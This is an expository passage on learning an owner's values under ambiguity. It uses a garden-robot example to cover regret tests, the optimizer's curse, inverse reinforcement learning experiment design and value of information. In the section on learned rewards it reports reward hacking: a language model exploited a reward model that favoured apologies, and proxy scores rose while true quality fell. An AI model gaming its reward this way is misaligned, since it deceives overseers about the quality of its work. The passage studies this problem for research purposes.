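The expected utility of replanting is p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1. Watering is worth 0.6 under both candidates, so the robot replants once p exceeds 0.8. Suppose the owner praises a neighbour's new flower beds, and the designers' likelihood makes that remark nine times as probable if U1 is the intended utility as if U2 is. Then p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the expected utility of replanting becomes 0.8, and the robot replants. If U2 is the intended utility, the robot gets −1 instead of the 0.6 from watering, a regret of 1.6. With a tolerance of 0.5, the test gives a probability of 0.1 that the plan's regret exceeds the tolerance.

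Before the remark, when p was 0.5, the robot planned to water, and the same test would have given a probability of zero. With a tolerance of 0.3, the test would have given 0.5, because watering loses 0.4 a day if U1 is intended. This loss is easy to overlook because it never shows up in the ratings, whereas a robot that replants by mistake finds out the same evening.

The test should therefore cover the whole plan rather than one day of it. Over ten days, watering every day has a regret of 4 if U1 is intended. Replanting once and then doing whichever job the rating indicates has a regret of 1.6 if U2 is intended, and none if U1 is.

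The probability in the test is only as good as the posterior. If the owner's remark were three times as probable under U1 instead of nine, p would be 0.75 and the robot would go on watering. Designers should report the regrets alongside the probability, since the numbers in the table don't depend on p. (An agent could even ignore p and choose the job whose largest regret is smallest, which here is watering.)

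### Testing a plan against many candidates

When there are infinitely many candidate utility functions, nobody can list them all, so Brown and Niekum (2017) sample them in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. One of their examples is a hospital robot that learns to lift patients out of bed by watching people do it. Its designers would first want a bound on how much worse its policy is than the best one. If the bound is too high, the robot can ask for more demonstrations.

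The method represents each reward function by its weights on known features of the states. The absolute values of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise multiplying every reward by a constant could make the regret arbitrarily large. The program draws many reward functions from the posterior, finds the best policy for each, and subtracts the value of the robot's own policy from the value of the best one. It then sorts these losses and reports a high quantile, with a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 samples, for example, it uses the 961st smallest loss as an upper bound on the 95th percentile, at 95 per cent confidence.

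The obvious alternative is a worst-case bound, which assumes that the demonstrator cares only about the feature on which the robot's visits differ most from the demonstrator's. Brown and Niekum find this bound much looser than theirs, since the reward function it assumes may be very improbable given the demonstrations. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a quantile bound to decide when a robot has seen enough demonstrations. On a simulated five-by-five grid with four features, the bounds were high after one or two demonstrations and close to zero after five or six.

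A quantile can fail to show a large but rare regret, though. At p = 0.9, the replanting robot's regret is 0 with probability 0.9 and 1.6 with probability 0.1. The 90th percentile of regret is therefore 0 and the 95th is 1.6, so designers who look only at the 90th percentile would approve the plan.

### When a source of data is sufficient for a use

Skalse and colleagues give an exact condition for harmless ambiguity. As before, f takes a reward function to the data it would produce. Let g take it to whatever the designers want to compute, such as the best policy. The data source is sufficient for that use if, for all reward functions R₁ and R₂,

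f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

For the data to be enough, any two reward functions that yield the same data must also yield the same result. Ratings of watering and neglect are the same under U1 and U2. These ratings are enough to choose a job while the ground is frozen, but not once replanting is possible.

A value learner averages over the candidate utility functions instead of picking one. If one plan is best under every candidate that fits the data, it is also best under any weighted average of them. The candidates' relative scales, which could change the robot's choice on its first day, then make no difference.

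Skalse and colleagues find that most of the common data sources are enough to compute an optimal policy, as long as the environment stays the same. Potential shaping, for example, leaves the optimal policy unchanged, so a robot that attributes the shaped rewards to its owner will still water the lawn correctly.

Error-free comparisons are an exception in some environments because they reveal only the order of the owner's preferences. Suppose the owner ranks a flowering lawn above a plain one and a plain one above bare earth. Utilities of 1, 0.9 and 0 fit this ranking, and so do 1, 0.2 and 0. If a new seed mix produces flowers or bare earth with equal probability, sowing it is worth 0.5 under both. The robot should keep the plain lawn if that lawn is worth 0.9 and sow if it is worth 0.2.

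The condition is stricter than the regret test in that a single pair of reward functions can violate it, even if both are improbable and following the wrong one would lose little reward. But it is too lenient in another way. Skalse and colleagues point out that practical learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so it may be prudent to require data that determine the ranking of all policies, not just which one is best.

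### Nearly optimal under one utility, far from it under another

An example in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows why the order matters. The learner knows the demonstrator's rewards but not her attitude to risk, which the paper represents as a utility function of the total reward. She has three actions, and two utility functions fit her behaviour. One describes a person who mostly wants the full prize of 1, and the other describes a person who is almost as happy with half of it.

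| Action | Total reward | Expected utility if she wants the full prize | Expected utility if she is content with half |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 0.5 for certain | 0.1 | 1.099 |
| Gamble | 1 with probability 0.09, otherwise 0 | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| Nothing | 0 for certain | 0 | 0 |

The demonstrator always takes the safe action, which is optimal under both utilities. Watching her for longer wouldn't help separate them, because the data are already her complete policy in this one environment. A learner that settles on the first utility has no reason to prefer the safe action to the gamble. Gambling loses nothing under that utility, but if she is content with half, it loses 1, about nine tenths of what she could have had. Mixing in a little of the third action gives a policy that falls short by any chosen amount up to 0.1 under the first utility and by at least 1 under the second.

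Lazzati and Metelli note that a learner whose only aim is imitation could copy the demonstrator's policy directly. A value learner that keeps both candidate utilities also does well. If it gives probability w to the second utility, the safe action beats the gamble by w in expected utility, because the two actions tie under the first utility and differ by 1 under the second. The learner goes wrong only if its planner's errors outweigh w. An algorithm that keeps only the most probable utility function loses this protection.

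### When the dynamics change

The dynamics of an environment are the probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. A learner often gathers data under one set of dynamics and acts under another, as when a robot trains in a slightly inaccurate simulation. Data that were sufficient in the first setting may then be useless in the second.

The faulty hose described earlier leaves the lawn green only 80 per cent of the time. One owner gets a utility of 1 from a green lawn and 0 from a dry one, while another gets 0.5 from a green lawn and 2 from a dry one, so both expect 0.8 from watering with it. Suppose that, on a single day, leaving the lawn alone is worth 0.7 to each owner. Both then want the robot to water. If someone repairs the hose so that watering always leaves the lawn green, watering becomes worth 1 to the first owner and 0.5 to the second, who would now rather the robot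 left the lawn alone.

The second owner's loss is only 0.2, but it could be far larger. An owner who gets −3 for green and 16 for dry also expects 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × 16 = 0.8 from the faulty hose, but she gets −3 from the repaired one. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the new dynamics differ from the old, for any target number, some reward function fits the old data perfectly and gives the action that expected reward under the new dynamics. The proof solves two linear equations, one for the old probabilities and one for the new, which always have a solution because the two sets of probabilities differ.

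This is less alarming when the change is small. If the repair raises the chance of a green lawn only from 0.8 to 0.81, an owner who gets −3 on average from the repaired hose must assign −75.2 to a green lawn and 304.8 to a dry one. A designer can reasonably give such rewards a negligible prior probability. The theorem covers every reward function that fits the data, while the regret test weights them by probability, so a plan can pass the test after a small change in the dynamics. It passes only because of the prior, since the extreme owner fits the data just as well.

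Rivals of this kind disappear if rewards depend only on the current state and the action, but potential shaping can still produce rewards that disagree about the plan once the environment changes. Suppose the original and shaped rewards for the lawn depend only on the state and the action. Watering a green lawn earns 1 under both, while leaving it alone earns 0 under the original rewards and 4.5 under the shaped ones. An owner with either set of rewards will water as long as neglect dries out the lawn. Then the council installs a sprinkler that keeps the lawn green whatever anyone does. With a discount factor of 0.9, watering forever is worth 10 to either owner, but leaving the lawn alone is worth 0 to the owner with the original rewards and 45 to the owner with the shaped ones. A robot that keeps watering for the second owner therefore has a regret of 35.

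This can happen even when the rewards are fully known, if the demonstrator's attitude to risk is not. In another of Lazzati and Metelli's examples, one action yields a total reward of 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1 with equal probability, and the other yields 0.25 or 0.75. The demonstrator picks the first, as she would under either of two utility functions. The dynamics then change so that the second action yields 1 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0. Under one utility function she should now switch, because the second action is worth 0.597 and the first 0.505. Under the other she should still pick the first, which is worth 0.7475.

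### The optimizer's curse

An agent that maximises estimated utility tends to choose untested actions. Smith and Winkler (2006) show in *The Optimizer's Curse* that if someone estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate, they should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased, because the highest estimate is likely to be one that was too high.

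Suppose three options are all worth exactly 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the average disappointment is 0.85. The disappointment shrinks when one option really is better than the others. Smith and Winkler (2007) put it at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, correcting the original paper's figure of 0.22. The disappointment grows with more options, and *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes a textbook's figure of about two standard deviations for thirty options.

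The garden robot would have this problem if it had thirty untried replanting designs, all really worth 0, and estimated their values with errors of this size. The best-looking design would have an estimate of about 2. Watering, which the owner has rated many times, has an accurate estimate of 0.6. The robot would choose the design and lose 0.6 because it knew less about the designs than about watering.

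To correct for this, Smith and Winkler combine each estimate with a prior before choosing. If the designers believe that the true values of such designs are normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, Bayes' rule multiplies each estimate by 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²) = 0.2. The estimate of 2 becomes 0.4, so the robot waters. A statistics blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse makes estimates too optimistic but doesn't make decisions worse. This is true when all the estimates are equally reliable and share a prior, because shrinking them by the same factor leaves their order unchanged. When some options are much less tested than others, the correction can also change which one is chosen.

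### Whether a Bayesian agent is already protected

If a value learner's posterior is right, its expected utilities already include Smith and Winkler's correction, because they are posterior averages. Among many gardens where the robot has p = 0.9, nine in ten owners would be of the first kind. Replanting would earn 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 on average, as the robot expected. Some owners would still lose their gardens, but the robot would have no systematic error left to correct.

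Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, objects that nobody can count on having the right posterior. Suppose that seven in ten owners are of the first kind, but the robot's p is too high by 0.15 in half of the gardens and too low by 0.15 in the other half. Where p is 0.55, the robot waters and gets the 0.6 it expected. Where p is 0.85, it replants, expecting 0.7, and gets 0.4 on average. The errors in p cancel out, but the robot replants only where p is too high, so the curse returns.

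The list of candidates may also be incomplete. An owner who rates watering 0.6, neglect 0.2 and replanting −5 would have produced the same ratings as the other candidates. If the designers never thought of her, the robot gives her probability zero, and the regret test leaves out her regret of 5.6. More data of the same kind won't reveal the omission.

Demski argues that even if the intended utility is on the list, its probability only sets the rate at which the agent trades it against the others, and doesn't guarantee it a share of what the agent achieves. At p = 0.9, the agent replants even though this gives U2 its worst possible result, because the expected gain under U1 (0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36) exceeds the expected loss under U2 (0.1 × 1.6 = 0.16). Demski grants that the worst case is less likely when candidates have a lot in common, as plausible ones usually will because they all had to fit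 the same evidence. But U1 and U2 agree wherever the owner has given ratings and nowhere else. *AISC team report*, from a project on limiting how hard an agent optimises, observes that the best-looking actions usually lie outside the regions where designers have a lot of data, so the agent has to rely on its prior to evaluate the actions it is most likely to choose.

The Bayesian reply therefore justifies the formula for choosing, but the regret test is still useful because a large regret under an unlikely candidate shows the designers which of their assumptions the plan depends on.

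### Learned rewards under optimisation

Language models provide evidence of how this works in practice. Developers often train them to maximise a proxy for what people want. Sometimes the proxy is the score from a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict people's judgements. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and the language model in training exploited this.

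*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures how the damage develops. Its proxy is the score an answer gets on a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer. The experiment trained language models on medical or scientific questions for 600 steps and also tracked a "gold" score, a stand-in for true quality, on questions from a different benchmark. In the main medical run, both scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy kept rising to 72 per cent. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. In the science run, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. Earlier work had found the same pattern when the proxy was a learned reward model.

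A proxy can be wrong and still be harmless to optimise. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a proxy equal to the true reward plus a constant ranks every answer correctly. Errors cause harm when they favour particular kinds of behaviour, because optimisation then produces more of that behaviour.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes a common precaution, which is to train several reward models and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. This resembles keeping several candidate utilities, and it has the same weakness if all the models share an error. Checking too early can also mislead. In the medical run, the proxy and the gold score both improved during the first 240 steps, so comparing them then would have been misleading. A regret test on an early, weakly optimised plan can be just as misleading,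 so designers need to test the plan the agent will carry out, and test again whenever the agent searches harder or gains new actions.

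## Choosing experiments that separate the candidates

If a plan fails the regret test, the robot needs evidence that tells the surviving candidates apart, and more of the same kind won't help. It has to watch its owner in a different situation or ask her about something new. How much it can learn depends on how freely it can choose the experiment.

### Halving every interval at once

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a learner that watches the same person carry out many tasks. The person has the same reward function θ in every task, and each task adds a reward R, which the learner knows. The person acts optimally for the sum of the two, and the learner has to find θ. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, R might reward parking in a given space, while θ covers whatever else makes driving good, such as leaving the neighbouring cars room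 to get out.

Adding a constant to θ never changes what she does, so the learner sets the reward of one reference state to 0. It knows only that every other state's reward lies between −1 and 1. If it can design the tasks, it proceeds as follows.

1. In each state s other than the reference state, it gives her two actions. She can stay in s for good or move to the reference state, which has no exit.
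2. It adds a known reward R(s) to each of those states.
3. It watches what she does. If she stays in s, then θ(s) + R(s) is at least 0, so θ(s) is at least −R(s). If she leaves, θ(s) is at most −R(s).
4. It picks the next R(s) so that −R(s) falls in the middle of the remaining interval, and repeats.

Suppose the reference state is a gravel yard, and R is the daily payment the owner receives while the garden is in a given state. A negative R is a charge. Her true reward is 0.3 for a flower bed and −0.6 for a dry lawn.

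| Demonstration | Flower bed: payment, choice | Interval left | Dry lawn: payment, choice | Interval left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0, stays | 0 to 1 | 0, leaves | −1 to 0 |
| 2 | −0.5, leaves | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5, leaves | −1 to −0.5 |
| 3 | −0.25, stays | 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.75, stays | −0.75 to −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.375, leaves | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.625, stays | −0.625 to −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.313, leaves | 0.25 to 0.313 | 0.563, leaves | −0.625 to −0.563 |
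| 6 | −0.281, stays | 0.281 to 0.313 | 0.594, leaves | −0.625 to −0.594 |
| 7 | −0.297, stays | 0.297 to 0.313 | 0.609, stays | −0.609 to −0.594 |

Each interval starts with width 2 and halves every time, so after n demonstrations its midpoint is wrong by at most 1/2ⁿ. Seven demonstrations bring the error down to at most 1/128, or about 0.008. Reaching an error of ε takes O(log(1/ε)) demonstrations, meaning at most a fixed multiple of log(1/ε), so ten times the accuracy takes only three or four more. The number of states doesn't affect this count, because each demonstration here shows her choice in all of them. A robot that could watch only one run at a time would need a run from every state.

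The payments also help the robot learn the scale of the owner's rewards. If there were no payments, multiplying all of her rewards by 10 would not change her behaviour. Amin and colleagues show that when payments are added, two reward functions lead to the same behaviour in every task only if they differ by a constant. The robot is measuring her rewards in units of payment, which works if she values the payments as it assumes. If a payment of 0.5 is worth only 0.25 to her, every estimate will be twice its true size.

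A learner that can rearrange the environment at will does not need payments. Amin and Singh begin with a knockout tournament in which the person chooses between many pairs of states in each experiment. With eight states, three experiments find her favorite and three more find her least favorite. In each remaining state, she can then stay or accept a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. If she is indifferent when α is 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Halving the range of possible values six times brings the error in every α below 0.01, for a total of twelve experiments. For d states, the number is O(log(d/ε)). This method recovers θ only up to a constant and a positive scale.

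### Choosing from a short menu

Because Amin and Singh consider it unrealistic that a learner could influence a person's environment so freely, they also study a learner that chooses from a fixed list of environments. After each experiment, some set of reward functions still fits everything the learner has seen. For its next experiment, the learner picks the environment that would eliminate the most of this set in the worst case, measured by either volume or prior probability.

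We can apply the same rule to the garden robot's first day, with the three jobs as the options. A rating of watering might eliminate only U3, which has probability 0.10. A rating of replanting eliminates at least 0.55 of the probability whatever the answer is, so the rule selects replanting.

This greedy rule considers only the next experiment, but given more experiments, it nearly matches the best possible strategy. If the best strategy can guarantee a certain reduction with n experiments, the greedy rule comes within ε of that reduction after n ln(V/ε) experiments, where V is the size of the initial set. For n = 5, V = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 23. The proof uses the fact that running an experiment later never eliminates more than running it earlier, because less of the set is left to eliminate.

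Amin and Singh tested the rule on simulated 10-by-10 mazes, where the learner placed the walls and watched an agent find its way. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. After 25 mazes, the greedy learner's largest error on any square was 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two methods that drew mazes at random. The lowest such error from a single maze was above 5.

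The rule doesn't account for the harm an experiment may do or whether its result would be useful. A robot following it would replant on the first day, at the risk of ruining the garden. Even when the ground is frozen and the answer can't change the plan, the robot would still prefer to ask about replanting.

### When someone else sets the tasks

A working robot usually can't choose its tasks. In the second setting of Amin and colleagues, "nature" chooses them and may do so adversarially. The agent proposes a policy for each task, and the person checks it. If its value is more than ε below that of her own policy, she counts a mistake and demonstrates what she would have done.

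The learner keeps an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in the space of reward functions, that is certain to contain θ. It acts as if the centre c were the true reward function. Let x list the discounted share of time its policy spends in each state, and let x* do the same for the policy she demonstrates. The value of a policy is then the sum of the rewards weighted by these shares. A mistake gives two inequalities:

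(θ + R) · (x* − x) > ε

(c + R) · (x* − x) ≤ 0

The first holds because she found the loss too large, and the second because the agent's policy was the best according to c. Subtracting them cancels R and leaves (θ − c) · (x* − x) > ε, so θ lies on a known side of a plane through the centre. The learner discards the other half and draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains.

Each mistake multiplies the volume by at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))), where d is the number of states excluding the reference state. When d = 10, the volume shrinks by at least 4.4 per cent per mistake. The cuts never remove the reward functions closest to θ, so the volume can't shrink forever, and the number of mistakes is at most 2d(d + 1) ln(4√d/ε), or O(d² log(d/ε)). With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, that allows about 1,570 mistakes.

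Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Amin and colleagues describe an adversary that asks about one state at a time and sets the task reward so that the learner has about an even chance of being wrong. One pass through ten states produces about five mistakes and halves each state's interval. Reaching an accuracy of 0.01 takes about seven passes, so any learner will make roughly 35 mistakes. For d states and accuracy ε, the lower bound on mistakes is a multiple of d log(1/ε). When the learner chose the tasks, it could ask all ten questions in one demonstration.

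More recent work measures the total utility lost over all tasks, in a version of the problem where the person reveals her choice every time. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (2025) gives a method whose total loss over T tasks is at most a multiple of d ln T, and proves that no method can guarantee less than a multiple of d. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (February 2026) still listed a practically useful bound that doesn't grow with T as an open problem. *Efficient Online Inverse Optimization with O(d) Regret* (September 2026) solved it by showing that the total loss can stay below a fixed multiple of d, however many tasks there are.

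None of these bounds guarantees that the learner will find θ. If the agent faces the same task every day, it can copy the first demonstration and never err again, although many reward functions still fit. An unfamiliar task may lead to a mistake, but the agent then learns something from it. Amin and colleagues prove that once no possible task could cause another mistake, the estimate is within ε of θ, but the agent can't reach that point by itself because it doesn't choose its tasks. The garden robot could water frozen ground for a thousand days without a mistake and make its first one after the thaw.

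The protocol resolves the robot's original deadlock. An owner with utility function U1 loses 0.4 on every day of watering, so if her tolerance is 0.3, she will reject the plan and demonstrate replanting. The ellipsoid algorithm learns nothing from days without a correction, but a value learner could. Once it has ruled out U3, a single day without a correction identifies U2, because such a day has probability 0 under U1 and 1 under U2. This inference holds only if the owner knows the best plan and always checks.

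Checking is harder when the person sees only the robot's actions, not its complete policy. Amin and colleagues have her judge each action and take over from the state where the robot erred, because she might never reach that state if she started from the beginning. A single run is a noisy sample of her policy, so the learner collects a batch of corrections each time before it rules out candidates. The bound on mistakes grows by a factor of about 1/ε².

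### Two discount factors, two environments

The learner can also tell the candidates apart using changes it did not arrange, such as the fall in the owner's discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5 when she was about to move house. The original and shaped rewards for the lawn predict different behaviour only after that change.

The robot can use this to calculate her rewards. The logarithm of the odds that she waters equals the immediate gain from watering plus γ times the extra value of having a green lawn tomorrow. If she waters on 73 per cent of days and later on 27 per cent, the log-odds fall from 1 to −1 while γ falls by 0.4. A green lawn tomorrow is therefore worth 2 / 0.4 = 5 more to her than a dry one, and the immediate gain from watering is 1 − 0.9 × 5 = −3.5, just as in the shaped rewards. (This shortcut works because she waters green and dry lawns equally often.)

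Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the general method for noisily rational people. A policy from one setting leaves one unknown number for each state, so policies from two settings leave two. Because both policies come from the same reward function, each state-action pair gives one linear equation in these unknowns. If the two settings differ enough, the equations determine the reward function up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that they fail to do so if shaping with one potential in the first setting and another in the second can produce the same new reward function.

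*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a test that designers can run before watching anyone. They build a matrix from the transition probabilities and discount factors and compute its rank, the number of independent equations it contains. For two settings with S states, the reward function is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2S − 1. The test extends to any number of people, or "experts", who share a reward function. All 100 of the paper's randomly generated pairs of 18-state settings passed it.

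Passing the test isn't always enough in practice. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations can be so nearly redundant that small errors in the observed policies cause large errors in the rewards. If the owner's discount factor fell only from 0.9 to 0.89, the shaped rewards would lead her to water on about 72 per cent of days instead of 73. Mistaking one frequency for the other would change the estimated value of a green lawn by 5, which is the whole quantity the robot is trying to measure.

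Some ambiguities remain no matter how many experts the agent observes. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with an exogenous variable, one that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather. An owner who loves rain and an owner who hates it may tend their gardens identically, since neither can control the weather. The difference between them is harmless if the robot can't control it either, but it would matter if the robot could put a roof over the garden.

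For this reason Rolland and colleagues also ask when the data are good enough for one particular new environment. They answer that the data are good enough when watching another expert in that environment would not narrow down the reward function further. In a simulated grid with wind, the learner never identified the rewards, but after four experts under different wind patterns, further experts added nothing. The reward function it had recovered then led to the right policy under a new wind pattern. A value learner rarely needs more than this if its designers know which environments it will face.

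### Learning from an opponent

An agent may also need to learn the goals of someone it is competing with. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who responds to it, as a poacher responds to ranger patrols. Suppose the rangers always patrol the north of a park and the poacher always hunts in the south. He may prefer the southern animals or just want to avoid the rangers, and repeating the same patrol won't show which. If the rangers move south because they assume he prefers the animals there, he may go north.

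Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games a learner restricted to any one leader policy can't reliably bring its loss below a certain level, even with infinite data. Their algorithm changes the policy at each step, picking the one whose response should reveal most about the follower's rewards, given the current estimate. The leader's eventual loss falls in proportion to 1/√K after K responses, so quadrupling the responses halves it, and no algorithm can improve on that rate. In a simulated anti-poaching task, the algorithm roughly matched or beat every alternative, including some that had the advantage of observing play at equilibrium.

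The guarantee requires a warm-up phase whose length grows exponentially with the size of the follower's rewards and with how sharply he responds to them. It also assumes that he responds to each patrol in his immediate interest, but a poacher who knew the rangers were studying him might do better by misleading them.

### Asking about states the agent is not in

All the experiments so far put someone in the relevant state. The garden robot could instead ask its owner, while it waters the lawn, how she would rate replanting. If she says 1, the robot learns that U1 is intended, and if she says −1, it learns that U2 is. It still earns 0.6 that day and avoids the regret of 1.6 that a trial would cause if U2 is intended. Answering takes only some of the owner's time and attention.

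*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes decoupled feedback, in which an agent can be in one state and receive information about the reward of another. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. The paper is mainly about faulty evidence. In one example, water from the shower makes a household robot's reward sensor fail, so that it reports the maximum reward there. If the robot can learn about the shower only while in it, it will get no evidence that the sensor is wrong. With decoupled feedback, it could ask someone about the shower while in the kitchen.

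Suppose the kitchen and the shower are each worth 0 or 1, and a fault may make what the robot hears false in at most one of the two rooms. If the robot hears in both rooms that the kitchen is worth 0 and the shower 1, both values must be correct, because any other values would require faults in both rooms. If it hears in each room only about that room, it can rule out only one of the four possible pairs of values, the one in which both reports are false.

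Everitt and colleagues generalise this result. Suppose faults affect at most q states. The agent can learn the whole true reward function if it can get information about every state either from a state known to be fault-free or from more than 2q different states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer, so three states are enough when at most one is faulty. Watching people act often fails this condition, because an action reveals mainly the value of nearby states. Stories and careful human evaluations can satisfy it, because they can describe any state from almost any other.

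Treating rewards as evidence, as a value learner does, isn't enough by itself. Everitt and colleagues construct environments with, for example, 100 risky states, of which at most two are faulty. An agent that can observe a state's reward only while in that state may lose 99 per cent of the available reward in the long run, even though it tries to maximise the true reward.

Decoupling protects against faults that depend on where the agent is. It doesn't help if the owner mispredicts how she would feel about replanting, since she will give the same wrong answer in the kitchen and on the lawn. The robot's likelihood function should allow for the chance of such a mistake.

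### Assumptions behind the guarantees

The halving method cannot correct for a mistaken choice. Suppose the owner mistakenly leaves the flower bed in the first demonstration. The interval becomes −1 to 0, and although her next six choices are correct, the estimate ends up at −0.008 when her true reward is 0.3. A mistake in the fifth demonstration, where her choice makes a difference of only 0.0125, leads to an error of about 0.02. A noisily rational person mostly makes mistakes of this less serious kind. But if she makes a mistake one time in ten, however much the choice matters, the probability that all seven choices are right is only 48 per cent. Repeating each demonstration three times and taking the majority choice raises it to 82 per cent.

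Mistakes do less damage when nature sets the tasks. For people who don't always act optimally, *Online Inverse Linear Optimization* proves a bound with an extra term that grows with the square root of the total utility they lose through their mistakes. But repetition and better algorithms can't correct for a habit, such as never watering on Sundays, unless the learner's model of the owner allows for it. Rolland and colleagues concede that real people don't follow the idealised model of noisy choice they use, although their results hold for a wider family of such models.

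Another assumption is that the experimenter can put the person in the required situations. The owner would have to live with a permanently dry lawn, or at least behave as if she did. If the robot only describes the situation to her, it again relies on her forecasts. Amin and colleagues show that the learner can still identify θ when the environment is fixed and the payments are freely chosen, provided that the owner's possible policies lead to sufficiently varied states. For example, if a sprinkler keeps the lawn green whatever she does, no payment will reveal what she thinks of a dry one.

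Her rewards must also stay the same between experiments. An owner who is about to move house may discount the future more, which helps the robot, but she may also stop caring about the lawn. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, note that ambiguity can arise at every step if rewards can change over time. They make progress by looking for the explanation with the fewest changes, which is reasonable for someone whose tastes are mostly stable. Data from several experts has the same problem, since two gardeners seldom want exactly the same thing.

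Most of these methods also count experiments but ignore what happens during them. The learner in the halving method aims only to find θ, and Bergerault and colleagues judge the leader by its final policy, regardless of what it lost while learning. In their proof, Everitt and colleagues use an exploration policy that acts at random until it has gathered all the evidence. This is safe only because they assume that the agent can always get from any state to any other, whereas a ruined garden may not recover. A value learner also has to gain utility while it learns, so on the last day of the season, with p = 0.5 and nobody to ask, the garden robot should water the lawn even though replanting would reveal exactly what its owner wants.

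## Deciding whether the next question is worth its cost

Even on the last day of the season, the garden robot could ask its owner about replanting before it starts work, but asking would take some of her time. The query cost is what an agent gives up to get one answer or one observed reward. The robot should ask only if it expects the answer to improve its choice of job by more than the query cost.

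### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from choosing after seeing an answer instead of before, by the agent's own beliefs. If y stands for a possible answer, then

VOI = Σ_y P(y) × maxₓ Σᵤ P(u | y) u(x) − maxₓ Σᵤ P(u) u(x)

To compute the first term, the agent updates on each possible answer separately, finds the action that would then be best, and averages the resulting expected utilities. The second term is the expected utility of the best action now.

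Suppose one day is left, and the owner will truthfully tell the robot whether she would like the garden replanted. Under U1 she says yes, and the robot replants and earns 1. Under U2 she says no, and it waters and earns 0.6. If it asks, the robot therefore expects p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.6 = 0.6 + 0.4p. Without the answer, it waters and earns 0.6 if p is below 0.8, or replants and expects 2p − 1 if p is above 0.8. The answer is worth the difference, which is 0.4p when p is below 0.8 and 1.6(1 − p) when p is above.

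| p | Best job now | Its expected utility | Expected utility with the answer | Value of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | Water | 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | Water | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | Either | 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | Replant | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| 0.98 | Replant | 0.96 | 0.992 | 0.032 |

The 0.4 and the 1.6 are the regrets from the earlier regret test. An answer that settles the matter completely removes all of the current plan's expected regret, so it is worth exactly that amount. If the question costs 0.05, the robot asks only when p is between 0.125 and about 0.969. The answer is worth most at p = 0.8, where the robot is undecided between two jobs, even though it is most uncertain about the owner at p = 0.5.

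### Good's theorem

A free answer never has negative value. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967 in reply to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if each probability is correct relative to its own evidence. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) covers Good's proof and several forerunners. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved the result independently in 1954.

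The proof is short. Let x* be the best action now. After any answer y, the agent can still take x*, so the action it picks must be at least as good by its new beliefs:

maxₓ Σᵤ P(u | y) u(x) ≥ Σᵤ P(u | y) u(x*)

When we multiply both sides by P(y) and sum over all the answers, the left side becomes the first term of the value of information. The right side becomes the second term, Σᵤ P(u) u(x*), because averaging the posteriors over the answers gives back the prior. So the difference between the two terms can't be negative.

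The same argument tells us when the value is zero. The two totals are equal only if the two sides are equal for every answer that could occur, which means that x* is still among the best actions whatever the answer is. While the ground is frozen, the robot will water whatever its owner says about replanting, so her answer is worth nothing. (Torsell's condition is slightly too strict, since it requires the set of best actions to be the same after every answer. If p = 0.5 and the owner's answers are right 80 per cent of the time, a yes raises p to exactly 0.8. Replanting then ties with watering, so the set changes, but the robot gains nothing.)

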